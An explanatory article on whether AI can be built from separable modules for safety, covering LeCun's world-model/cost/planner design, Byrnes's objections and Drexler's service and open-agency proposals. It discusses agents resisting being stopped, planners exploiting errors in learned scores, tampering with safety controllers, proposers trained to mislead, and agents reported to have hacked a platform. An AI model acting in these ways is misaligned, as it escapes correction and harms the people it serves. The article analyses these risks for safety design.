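# Whether AI systems can be built from separable, independently specified modules for safety

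## What an AI module is and what separation is meant to achieve

A module is a part of a system that does one job and that engineers can specify, test and replace without redesigning the rest. Cars and operating systems are built from modules. Most recent AI systems, by contrast, are built around a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers do not write down the resulting behaviour, and they cannot remove the part responsible for a mistake.

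Some safety researchers want to build AI from parts with separate jobs. One part would predict outcomes, a second would score those outcomes by how much people would want them, a third would choose what to do, and a fourth would check the choice. Whether this can work depends a lot on what "separate" means, a question that software engineers, systems theorists and philosophers of mind asked earlier.

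### Modules, interfaces and specifications

The software engineer David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would follow the flowchart, with separate modules to read, rotate, sort and print, and a fifth to run the others in order. These modules all work directly on shared tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, a single module stores the lines, and every other module has to call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line nine. Changing how the computer packs characters into memory would mean changing every module in the flowchart design, but only the storage module in the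 alternative.

Parnas called the principle information hiding. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and gives each module one of them to hide from the others. An interface is the defined set of inputs and outputs through which a module affects the rest of the system, and Parnas wanted it to reveal as little as possible about the module's inner workings. He also noted that the two versions of the program could be identical once assembled into running code, in which case the separation would exist only in the code that people read and modify. This is awkward for AI because a trained network exists only in its running form.

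A specification is a statement of what a module or system must do, precise enough to check. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a statement of what the task should achieve and a description of how to verify an answer. For "solve x³ − x = 0" the two coincide, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. For most requests that people type to a language model, both are vague. A developer who cannot say what each component should do also cannot say what a system built from those components should do.

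The parts of real systems also affect one another, and Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, worked out how much of this interaction a division into parts can tolerate. He imagined a building perfectly insulated from the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. If r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference, and these rates are arranged in a grid with cubicles grouped by room, the large values fall in blocks along the diagonal and every value outside the blocks is below some small ε.

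Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building behaves. Time scale therefore matters when testing AI modules, because two parts that look independent in an afternoon's test might still affect each other over a year, through shared logs or repeated retraining.

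The philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book on the mind listed nine marks of a mental module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) treats one of them, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated system can use only its input and its own store of information while it works. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

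A safety checker plausibly needs encapsulation, since its verdict should not shift with the reasoning of the part it checks. But the illusion also shows that an encapsulated part can stay wrong after the rest of the system has the correction. Fodor thought that in humans only perception and language were modular, and that forming beliefs and deciding what to do were not, though later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers disagree. Engineers need not copy the human mind, but the safety proposals would, roughly, separate beliefs from decisions.

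### A hospital robot in four parts

Six delivery robots started work in two Moscow hospitals in March 2026. By July they had covered more than two thousand kilometres, carrying loads that included medicines from the pharmacy, according to the Russian newspaper Российская газета (*В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи*, 2026). Suppose a robot of this kind has four modules.

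The robot's world model predicts what will happen, such as where patients and staff will be in the next minute, and what would follow from an action, such as how they would move if the robot came round the corner. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes such a model in mathematical notation. The model builds an internal state z<sub>t</sub> from past observations and actions, then gives a probability distribution over the next state, p(z<sub>t+1</sub> | z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), for each possible action a<sub>t</sub>.

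The robot's preference model scores outcomes by how much people would want them. Developers call a preference model a reward model if they train it on human judgements and use its scores to train another model or select that model's outputs. A reward function is, more generally, a rule that gives each state or action a number, which the agent should maximize. Kapse (2026) explains in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that common reward functions in self-driving research reward progress towards a goal or penalize collisions.

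The planner uses a goal and predictions to choose actions, in this case a route. The verifier checks whether the route meets a specification, and can reject it.

| From | To | What crosses the interface | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | World model | A candidate route with speeds | Why the planner is considering it |
| World model | Preference model | Predicted outcomes, each with a probability | Anything the format has no field for, such as a patient's unsteady walk |
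| Preference model | Planner | One number per outcome | Which consideration produced the number |
| Planner | Verifier | The chosen route | The alternatives |
| Verifier | Motors | Permission, or an order to stop | How close the call was |

Suppose the preference model gives 10 points for a delivery, subtracts 1 per minute, and subtracts 200 for brushing against a patient. The ward corridor takes two minutes with a 3% chance of contact, so its expected score is 10 − 2 − 6 = 2. The service lift takes five minutes with a 0.1% chance, so it scores 10 − 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, and the planner picks the lift. Then a patient in the corridor steps behind a linen trolley, the world model loses track of them, and the estimated chance of contact there drops to 0.1%. The corridor now scores 7.8, so the planner sends the robot that way, even though the preference model and the planner both met their specifications.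 Wang and colleagues use a similar hypothetical, in which a robot's internal state loses a hidden obstacle, to argue that safety analysis has to trace errors from one module to another. A verifier that uses the same predicted positions would also approve the route, but one with its own laser scanner might stop the robot.

These parts do not have to be separate. A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which an agent picks an action in each situation, and a single network can implement the whole policy. End-to-end training trains all parts together on the final result, so each part adapts to the others. Kapse describes an extreme case in cars, where one learned policy turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking. Wang and colleagues still recommend telling the functions apart when something goes wrong, because a bad prediction and a bad objective need different repairs. This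 is a way to analyse the system, but it does not create a boundary inside the network.

### Three things called modularity

People use "modularity" to mean separate components that someone designed, separation between functions that develops inside a network during training (emergent modularity), or a division of roles among whole AI systems. People arguing about modular AI often switch between these meanings, though a system can have any one of the three without the others.

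Parts of a network that are designed to be separate may not learn distinct functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks from two modules, gave each module its own image of a handwritten digit, and set a task that required the modules to share only about one bit of information. The modules specialized only weakly unless there were almost no connections between them.

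Something similar happens in large language models with a mixture-of-experts design, where a router sends each word or piece of a word to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that in six such models the neurons that matter most for a subject such as medicine or code lie across several experts, and that those experts serve other subjects as well, although the name "expert" suggests that each handles one subject. Jackson (2026), in the lecture slides *modularity in software*, calls it fragmentation when one function spreads over several modules and conflation when one module holds several functions, and treats both as faults.

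*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It gives a readable label to each of the 128 experts in one layer of a model, including "Java and Android programming" and "graph algorithms and blockchain protocols". A language model wrote the labels, and the second is an odd pairing. Even if every label is right, the designers created the experts without assigning them topics, and training determined what each one handles.

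Separation can also appear in a network without anyone designing or specifying it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on eleven cognitive tasks. In one type of network, they could not disable one task while sparing another by removing groups of neurons, but they could by removing carefully chosen directions in the network's overall activity, which cut across all the neurons.

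Dividing roles among whole systems is the easiest kind of modularity to build, and developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often with software tools) do it routinely. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which a planner, an executor, verifiers and a safety monitor exchange structured messages. But one model often fills several of these roles, which weakens the separation. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes a separate verification layer, acknowledges that its model-based judges tend to miss what the actor misses, because they are the same model and use the same tool outputs.

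Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver for its driverless taxis, a simulator to train and test the driver, and a critic to grade it, all derived from one underlying model. The company says that a good critic keeps the driver from evaluating its own performance. That may be true, but Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure, in which parts that share data and internal representations fail together.

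### What separation is supposed to buy

Proponents of separation hope to test each module alone. Simon illustrates how much work this could avoid with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind search takes about fifty billion billion attempts, but if every dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about five hundred. A checkable specification for a module works like the click, because the tester can use it to confirm that the module is right whatever state the others are in. Without one, the tester has to try whole combinations of modules.

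Separation is also meant to let engineers replace a faulty part. If the hospital robot's world model keeps mispredicting wheelchairs, the hospital should be able to install a better one and keep everything else. This works if the other parts rely only on the world model's interface. But after end-to-end training, they may well have adapted to the old model's particular errors, and a more accurate replacement could then make the robot perform worse.

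Another hope is that people could read what passes between modules. After a near miss, an investigator could check the logged predictions and scores to see which was wrong. But readable messages can leave out useful information. Kapse points out that object detection in a car usually passes on only a box and a label, dropping context that the planner could have used. Waymo's components send each other readable objects and road features along with learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry more information but that people can't read directly. An investigator could therefore read only some of what was passed, which might not include the part that decided the outcome.

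The hope most specific to AI safety is that the goal can be written down separately from the capability. A hospital that wants quiet corridors after ten at night could then change its robot's preference model without changing the robot's knowledge of how people move. Tesla's experience counts against this. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company's old modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla switched to an end-to-end system, which spares engineers from writing the values down but has no separate component where anyone can look them up.

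Waymo moved partly in the same direction. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights became unmaintainable at scale, so the company merged them into fewer, larger models. It kept a separate validation layer, which it calls non-negotiable, that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Both companies are describing their own products, and hospital corridors differ from roads. Still, it seems significant that Waymo insists on a boundary around the checker, where the specification is easiest to write.

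Anyone judging a proposal for modular AI can put four questions to it.

1. Can the part be specified? "Stay half a metre from people" is something a verifier can check. "Do not alarm patients" is not, until someone decides what counts as alarm and how a robot would measure it.
2. Can it be obtained? A specification for a preference model does not produce one. Someone has to learn it from what people say and do, and it must then survive distribution shift, a difference between the situations in its training data and those it now meets. A model built from adult wards will sooner or later meet a children's ward.
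3. Does it stay separate? If engineers retrain the whole robot on delivery times, the world model's output can drift towards whatever makes the planner fast, and stop being a prediction of where people are.
4. Do guarantees on the parts carry over to the whole? A preference model can be accurate on every ordinary route, and a planner can reliably find the route with the highest score. Put together, they can still produce overoptimization, which means pushing a score so hard that the thing it was meant to measure gets worse.

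## Dividing an agent into a world model, a cost and a planner

The best-known design for an agent with a separate goal module comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes six modules and sketches each one, but does not build any of them.

### Six modules

LeCun calls the planner an actor. His agent has a cost module in place of the hospital robot's preference model, and this module gives higher numbers to worse states.

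| Module | Job | In the hospital robot | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to suit the task | Switches from delivering insulin to returning to the charger | Left open |
| Perception | Estimates the current state from sensor readings | Locates the robot, beds and people | Learned |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from an action | Guesses where the patient behind the trolley will step | Learned |
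| Cost | Gives each state a single number | Penalizes contact, delay and a low battery | Part fixed, part learned |
| Short-term memory | Stores states with their costs | Keeps a record of the current round | Storage |
| Actor | Searches for the cheapest sequence of actions | Proposes a route with speeds | A search, plus a learned policy for quick reactions |

The cost of a state s is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write by hand and training never changes. TC is the trainable cost, also called the critic. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms, so IC(s) = u<sub>1</sub>IC<sub>1</sub>(s) + u<sub>2</sub>IC<sub>2</sub>(s) + …, where one term might measure contact and another battery charge.

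The critic predicts the future intrinsic cost. Memory stores the state at some time τ and the intrinsic cost a little later, at τ + δ. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its output for the earlier state, TC(s<sub>τ</sub>), and the cost that followed, IC(s<sub>τ+δ</sub>). With an accurate critic, the agent doesn't have to simulate far into the future.

LeCun describes the intrinsic cost as the agent's own discomfort, with examples such as overheating, low power and too few new experiences. Unlike a preference model, it reflects people's welfare only if one of its terms penalizes their suffering. LeCun spends about a sentence suggesting such terms, including one that would make the agent find human pain unpleasant.

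### One planning cycle

Suppose the robot stands at a junction, with the ward corridor on one side and the service lift on the other. Perception turns the laser and camera readings into an estimate of the current state, s[0]. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as going down the corridor at walking pace. The world model predicts the state after each action, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.

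Next, the actor changes the sequence to bring the total down. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a tiny change in the module's input would change its output. The actor can therefore calculate that passing 20 centimetres further from a doorway would lower the cost, without trying routes at random. When the total stops falling, the robot carries out only the first action or first few, stores the state and its cost in memory, and starts again with fresh sensor readings. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns the world model and much of the cost.

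Suppose the penalties are still 1 per minute and 200 for contact, and the robot simulates one minute ahead and relies on the critic for the rest. (LeCun adds the critic's estimate at every step, but the effect is similar.) The first minute in the corridor has a 1.5% chance of contact, so its expected penalty is 1 + 3 = 4. The critic's estimate for the rest is another 4, which makes 8. For the lift, the first minute adds 1 and the critic's estimate is 4.2, which makes 5.2, so the robot takes the lift.

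Now suppose the critic learned mostly from night rounds, when the corridor is empty. It predicts a cost of 1 for the rest of the corridor instead of 4, so the total drops to 5 and the robot goes past the patients, even though the fixed cost hasn't changed.

### Why LeCun calls it controllable

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". He contrasted his design with large language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. For a thousand tokens and an e of 0.1%, that is 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. The second assumption fails for a model that checks and revises its work.

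In LeCun's design, engineers would instead write guardrail costs, which are immutable terms that apply to every predicted state in a plan. They could also make the planner prepare for the worst case. If the patient by the door will probably stay put but might step out, an average-case planner multiplies the 200 points by a small probability, whereas a worst-case planner counts all 200. A developer would change the agent's behaviour by editing a term, instead of collecting thousands of examples of good conduct and hoping that the model generalizes from them. LeCun also argues that an objective is more robust than a programmed routine, because the agent can find another way to meet it when conditions change.

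But the 2022 design has two gaps that matter for the safety claim. First, the terms of the intrinsic cost are immutable, but the configurator sets their weights, so it could turn the contact penalty's weight down to zero. Second, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the things still to be defined.

The other gap arises because planning is slow. LeCun therefore gives the agent a second mode, in which a learned policy goes straight from the perceived state to an action without using the world model or the cost. The policy learns by imitating the planner's past choices. If a child runs out in front of the hospital robot, this is probably the mode that responds, and the guardrails affect its response only through what the policy learned in training.

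### AMI Labs and LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he reportedly raised $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI Labs says on its website that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails" and lists healthcare and robotics among its markets, but it does not say what the guardrails would measure. In September 2026, the company's Michael Rabbat described it as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Outsiders therefore have no AMI product on which to test the safety claim.

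LeCun's case for world models now rests partly on safety. Choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous", he said in April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). That seems right, but *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested agents built on language models and found that relying more on a world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety. Using predictions to constrain actions helped with some models and in some environments, but it took much more computation and could reduce the number of completed tasks. LeCun would presumably answer that world models should not be attached to language models.

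LeCun is not worried about losing control of AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed leaky sandboxes (environments meant to isolate a program) and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, his own proposal has a similar problem. A planner that minimizes a cost also does exactly what the cost specifies, so its safety depends on the cost being right.

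In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In his earlier Harvard slides, he said that language models, the alternative to his design, cannot be made non-toxic, so he appears to have softened his criticism of them.

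### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on agents of roughly this kind, has written the most detailed criticism of the cost module. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI. But he argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost to achieve that, and that LeCun's suggestions would probably produce a machine with no concern for people.

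Byrnes starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun lists as likely terms in the cost. An agent that minimizes the cost of a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain resources, stay switched on and keep people from changing the goal. Byrnes thinks deleting the three terms would not help much, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. He also thinks treating the machine well would not be enough. People respond to kindness partly because they have social drives, which a sociopath can lack while still feeling hunger and pain.

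So the cost needs terms that make the agent care about people. LeCun does not say how to write them, and Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his proposal, workers watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether people nearby are happy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and install its "prosociality" score in the intrinsic cost.

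Byrnes gives an example of what could go wrong, in which a machine straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin. The people are happy, spend time in its company and thank it, so its score is nearly perfect. He does not claim that the machine would do exactly this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind is pretty likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

Two learned models have to be right about situations unlike any in their training data. The prosociality score has to extend the workers' ratings to whatever the agent later sees, and the critic has to extrapolate from past costs to untried plans. Ordinary distribution shift would make both err at random, but the planner searches for plans with low cost, and a plan can have a low cost because it is good or because one of the models is wrong about it. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing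 its own, and discovers a strange texture that maximizes the score. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in the world model, where optimization favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The planner can therefore exploit errors in three learned models. Researchers have measured this kind of overoptimization in preference models.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. The hospital robot chooses among routes and speeds. A comfort score trained on faces might be highest beside sedated patients, who never look alarmed, so the robot might loiter in intensive care, but staff would notice the nuisance. A few hand-written terms for distance, speed and force may well be enough for this robot, though they would not amount to concern for people. Byrnes is concerned with systems that could invent technology, whose options include plans that no one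 would think to test. Success with the robot's terms would not show how to write a cost for such a system.

Byrnes also objects to the order of the work. If someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and covered its attitude to humans in a few sentences, he says, people would want that settled before anything else. Researchers who perfect the world model first could end up knowing how to build a capable, callous agent but not a kind one. LeCun's defenders can reply that a vision paper treats every module sketchily, and that kind humans exist, which suggests the problem has a solution. Byrnes often makes the second argument himself but thinks it is weak, because kindness might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community.

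### A fixed cost and a changing world model

In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is computed from states that perception and the world model represent as long lists of numbers. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that this makes the prosociality score more robust than one computed from pixels. Byrnes replies that it might, but that workers would then have to label internal states they cannot interpret. He also can't see how an immutable cost would work when learning keeps changing the numbers it is computed from.

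Suppose that when the robot is installed, the 40th number in its state z is the distance to the nearest person, and the cost module adds a penalty whenever this falls below half a metre. Engineers then retrain the world model on footage from a new ward, after which the 12th number is the distance and the 40th is battery charge. Every state z has become Pz, where P is the reordering. A predictor reordered in the same way is exactly as accurate as before, so the change cannot be detected from the training error. But C(Pz) is not C(z), and the cost module now penalises a flat battery instead of crowding a patient. Real drift would probably be gradual and harder to spot, with one number coming to mix distance with something else.

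Information can also be lost before it reaches the cost module. LeCun's preferred world model predicts a summary of the next state instead of every pixel. Meta AI explains that the network that produces the summary may drop details that are hard to predict. This is reasonable for leaves moving in the wind, but a patient's stumble is also hard to predict, and the cost module cannot penalize a stumble that the summary omits. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact the agent needs to choose safely.

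The commenters proposed two solutions. Separate networks could translate the world model's states into readable text, though the reader who suggested this did not know how to train them alongside the critic. Alternatively, the world model could learn slowly, perhaps changing little over five years, so that the cost, the critic and human understanding could keep up with it. Slow learning might suit a hospital, which could freeze the world model between certified versions. But it would sacrifice much of what LeCun wants from the design, because his agent is supposed to improve its world model by comparing predictions with what happens next.

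### A proposed modification

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes. The main addition is an "Altruism Controller", which records how much of a plan's cost usually comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones such as power and resources. The normal balance depends on context, since battery use can reasonably dominate the planning of a single arm movement, but people's welfare should dominate the plan for a day. If instrumental terms account for far more of a plan's cost than usual, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor.

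This would catch a hospital robot that began planning its rounds around charging points, but not the heroin case, because a plan that exploits an error in the prosociality score looks unusually social. According to the post, the controller could fail and the robot might tamper with it, but a robot able to do so could also tamper with the intrinsic cost.

To handle unfamiliar situations, the post suggests adding critics that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, scientific reasoning and so on. It admits that people disagree about these subjects and that the project would be enormous. A commenter had no idea what code to write, even supposing that only one person's opinion counted.

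In another exchange, under Byrnes's post, he says that it helps to have separate data structures for the world model and the critic, whose location, role and training rule are known, even if each is full of unreadable numbers. One reader replies that the modules' names could mislead, because the actor and critic are likely to develop specialized world models of their own, and values may leak into the world model. Byrnes answers that the danger he has in mind arises even when each module does the job its name suggests. He also thinks that if engineers could see well enough inside the trained critic, they might be able to check the agent's motives directly, without a perfect intrinsic cost. This is probably the best argument for the division, because a separate critic gives investigators somewhere to look even if Byrnes's objection is correct.

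### A goal module that others can replace

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), the roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield describe a robot whose ethics layer predicted the results of possible actions and scored them by how good they were for a person. The person was playing a shell game, and the robot could tell where the ball was and helped them pick the right cup. When the researchers made a small change to how the layer scored outcomes, the robot began to compete with the player. After another small change, it worked to make the player lose.

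Everything else in the robot stayed the same, because a robot needs the same knowledge to help someone win as to make them lose. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that laws must do so. Their robots were simple, but the same problem applies to any agent with a separable goal. In the hospital robot, changing the sign of the contact penalty would make the planner choose actions that hit patients. People can also retrain an end-to-end network to do harm, but that takes data and computing power, while changing the sign only takes a text edit.

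LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be closed to outside modification. That would block harmful changes, but it would also stop a hospital from adding a term for quieter corridors after ten at night. A supplier has to decide who may change which terms of the cost, and then enforce that decision with ordinary computer security.

### What to ask for in a cost module

A hospital considering such a robot should ask for the cost function itself, including the inputs, units and weight of every term. If a term is a learned score for patient comfort, the supplier should say who rated the examples and on which wards, and show how the score behaves on patients unlike those in the examples.

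Safety terms should use measured quantities such as distance and speed wherever possible. The cost module also needs predicted distances to score a plan, so the supplier has to show that the world model's output still means what it meant when the cost was written. One way is to keep a few thousand recorded scenes with the correct cost of each and rerun them after every update. If an update changes the cost of a scene, it should not be used on the ward until someone has explained the change.

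Each safety term needs a minimum weight that the configurator cannot go below, and the fast reactive policy needs its own check because it bypasses the cost. Changes to a sign or a weight should require two people and leave a record.

The supplier should run the planner in simulation for much longer than it would run on the ward, collect the plans with the lowest cost, and have nurses review them. Any plan the nurses would not want carried out results from an error in the cost, the critic or the world model, and the supplier should be able to say which. Testing the module on typical routes will reveal little, because the planner does not choose typical routes.

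## Dividing work among AI systems with limited roles

LeCun's agent has one cost module for everything it does. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that developers should put everything into one agent. He would divide the work among many AI systems with limited jobs and leave the overall goal with the people who assign the jobs.

### Comprehensive AI Services

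Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI systems as services, each of which does a bounded task for a person or another service. His main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned the input text into output text. A very good translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but if developers train it for quality and economy, it will use that knowledge only to translate.

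In Drexler's account, a collection of AI services such as translators and image recognizers becomes general only when it can also develop new services. If a hospital needs a program that spots dangerous drug combinations and none exists, development services would interpret the request, ask for clarification, build and test the program, and monitor it in use. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that the C in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

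CAIS also separates learning from use. Developers can pool data from many deployed systems, use it to train a new version centrally, test that version, and release it with its weights fixed. The program on the ward does not modify itself, so the hospital runs the same version the developers tested.

Drexler's safety argument relies on giving AI systems limited goals. Byrnes's objection to LeCun relied on instrumental convergence, which Drexler accepts for goals that are unlimited in scope and extend indefinitely into the future. But a system whose only task is to produce a staff rota by noon gains nothing by staying switched on until the evening. Drexler points out that even a highly intelligent system could have a small goal, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to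 warn that such a system could have a terrible goal.

He applies this to an example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody would plausibly organize cancer research as a single task. Different people already develop techniques, run experiments, allocate money, review rivals' proposals and treat patients, and the law requires oversight of much of this work. AI systems could take over a large share of these jobs without any one system having "cure cancer" as its goal.

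This deals with Soares's example as long as developers choose to divide the work. Drexler thinks they would lose little by doing so, which would leave bad actors as the main danger. But commercial pressure to turn tools into agents affects well-meaning developers too.

### Separate systems to propose, criticize, act and audit

Once large language models had arrived, Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), described more concretely who would do what. Several models propose plans in response to a prompt. Other models criticize and compare the plans, and people choose one. Specialized agents carry it out in small steps while independent systems monitor the results, so that people can revise the plan. (David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, despite the name, is a different design that relies on mathematical checks.)

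In an open agency, the plan must be written down because a different system will carry it out, whereas a single agent's plan may exist only as activity inside a network. People discard most of the plans, and a bad explanation is a good reason to discard one. The goal is part of a prompt, so people can change it by writing another prompt.

Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) adds rules for each role. A model gets designated inputs, a list of permitted actions, and a task short enough to finish in one episode, after which it keeps no memory. The task could still be to write a ten-year plan, if the model can do that in an hour. If a job needs lasting memory, people should be able to read and audit what the models store. No single proposal, judgement or action should have high stakes, because Drexler is designing for models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious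 mistakes.

He recommends an open agency for slower work, such as redesigning the delivery system that the hospital robot belongs to. Driving and board games need fast decisions, and a single agent can handle them well. The robot's planner should likewise keep choosing its own route down the corridor.

### Redesigning medicine deliveries

Suppose a hospital wants urgent medicines to reach every ward within 20 minutes, without hiring more porters. It might set up these roles.

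| Role | Inputs | Outputs | Time limit | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three proposers | The goal, a budget, floor plans, six months of delivery records without patients' names | One plan each, with costs, expected delays and reasons to stop early | One hour | Run simulations and write a plan |
| Two critics | The plans without their authors' names, the same records, past incident reports | A list of faults, with evidence for each | One hour per plan | Run simulations and query records, but not edit plans |
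| Chief pharmacist and ward managers | The plans and the criticisms | A chosen plan, or a request for new ones | One week | Approve, amend, reject, set the budget |
| Executors | One step of the chosen plan, such as a new timetable for one ward | The completed step and a log | Two weeks | Change that timetable and book robots, but not buy equipment or alter prescriptions |
| Auditor | The logs, plus pharmacy scans and nurses' reports that executors cannot edit | A weekly report to the pharmacist | The length of the trial | Read records and pause a step, but not change the plan |

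One proposer suggests combining the robots' rounds, which would cut them from 40 a day to 24. A critic compares the new timetable with meal times and finds that insulin would reach one ward 25 minutes after breakfast. The pharmacist rejects the plan, so the proposer's serious mistake wastes only an hour or two of the hospital's computing time. The pharmacist then picks another plan, which reserves one robot for urgent requests, and tries it on a single ward. The auditor's scans show that urgent antibiotics arrive on time during the day, but at night, when the reserved robot is usually charging, they arrive 12 minutes late. The pharmacist stops the trial and includes this finding in the next request to the proposers.

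The arrangement depends heavily on the people who choose between plans. If developers reward a proposer whenever someone accepts its plan, training will favour persuasive plans, including misleading ones. Drexler's 2019 report suggests rewarding the results of adopted plans instead. Developers would grade a proposer on how well its plans worked on the wards that tried them, not on how often the pharmacist accepted them.

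A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* asked what the proposal adds to giving an organization some AI tools, which is already happening. Drexler mostly agrees that the two are similar. He writes that people often use AI this way today, by asking for alternatives and picking one, and he claims that the pattern still works when the models become extremely capable. He supports this mainly by analogy with human institutions. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he observes that nobody involved in a Moon mission understands all of it, and the spacecraft still arrives. This is decent evidence that divided work can achieve difficult things, but weaker evidence about safety, since no human organization has had to contain a member far cleverer than the rest.

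### One model in every role

Drexler stresses that he is dividing roles and that competence need not be divided. A single model of any capability could fill every row of the table except the pharmacist's. The proposer and the critic might have identical weights and different prompts. *Role Architectures* presents this as an advantage, because adding a role may then take no more than a new prompt, and extra checks use computing time instead of salaries. (A commenter on the open agency model guessed that the checks would multiply the computing needed by ten to twenty.)

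In this design, the copies are separated by what each one receives and what it may do. A hospital can verify these limits from access settings and logs, without examining the model's internals. But the copies also share blind spots, a problem the VReAct paper acknowledges in the judges of its own verification layer. If the model does not know that a certain vaccine has to stay cold, it will propose a route without refrigeration, approve that route as a critic, and find nothing odd in the logs as an auditor.

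### Soares's dilemma

Soares objected to AI services in general in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), the year before the open agency model appeared. He expects that if developers split AI into services, either the services will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem, which is how to get a capable system to pursue what people intend.

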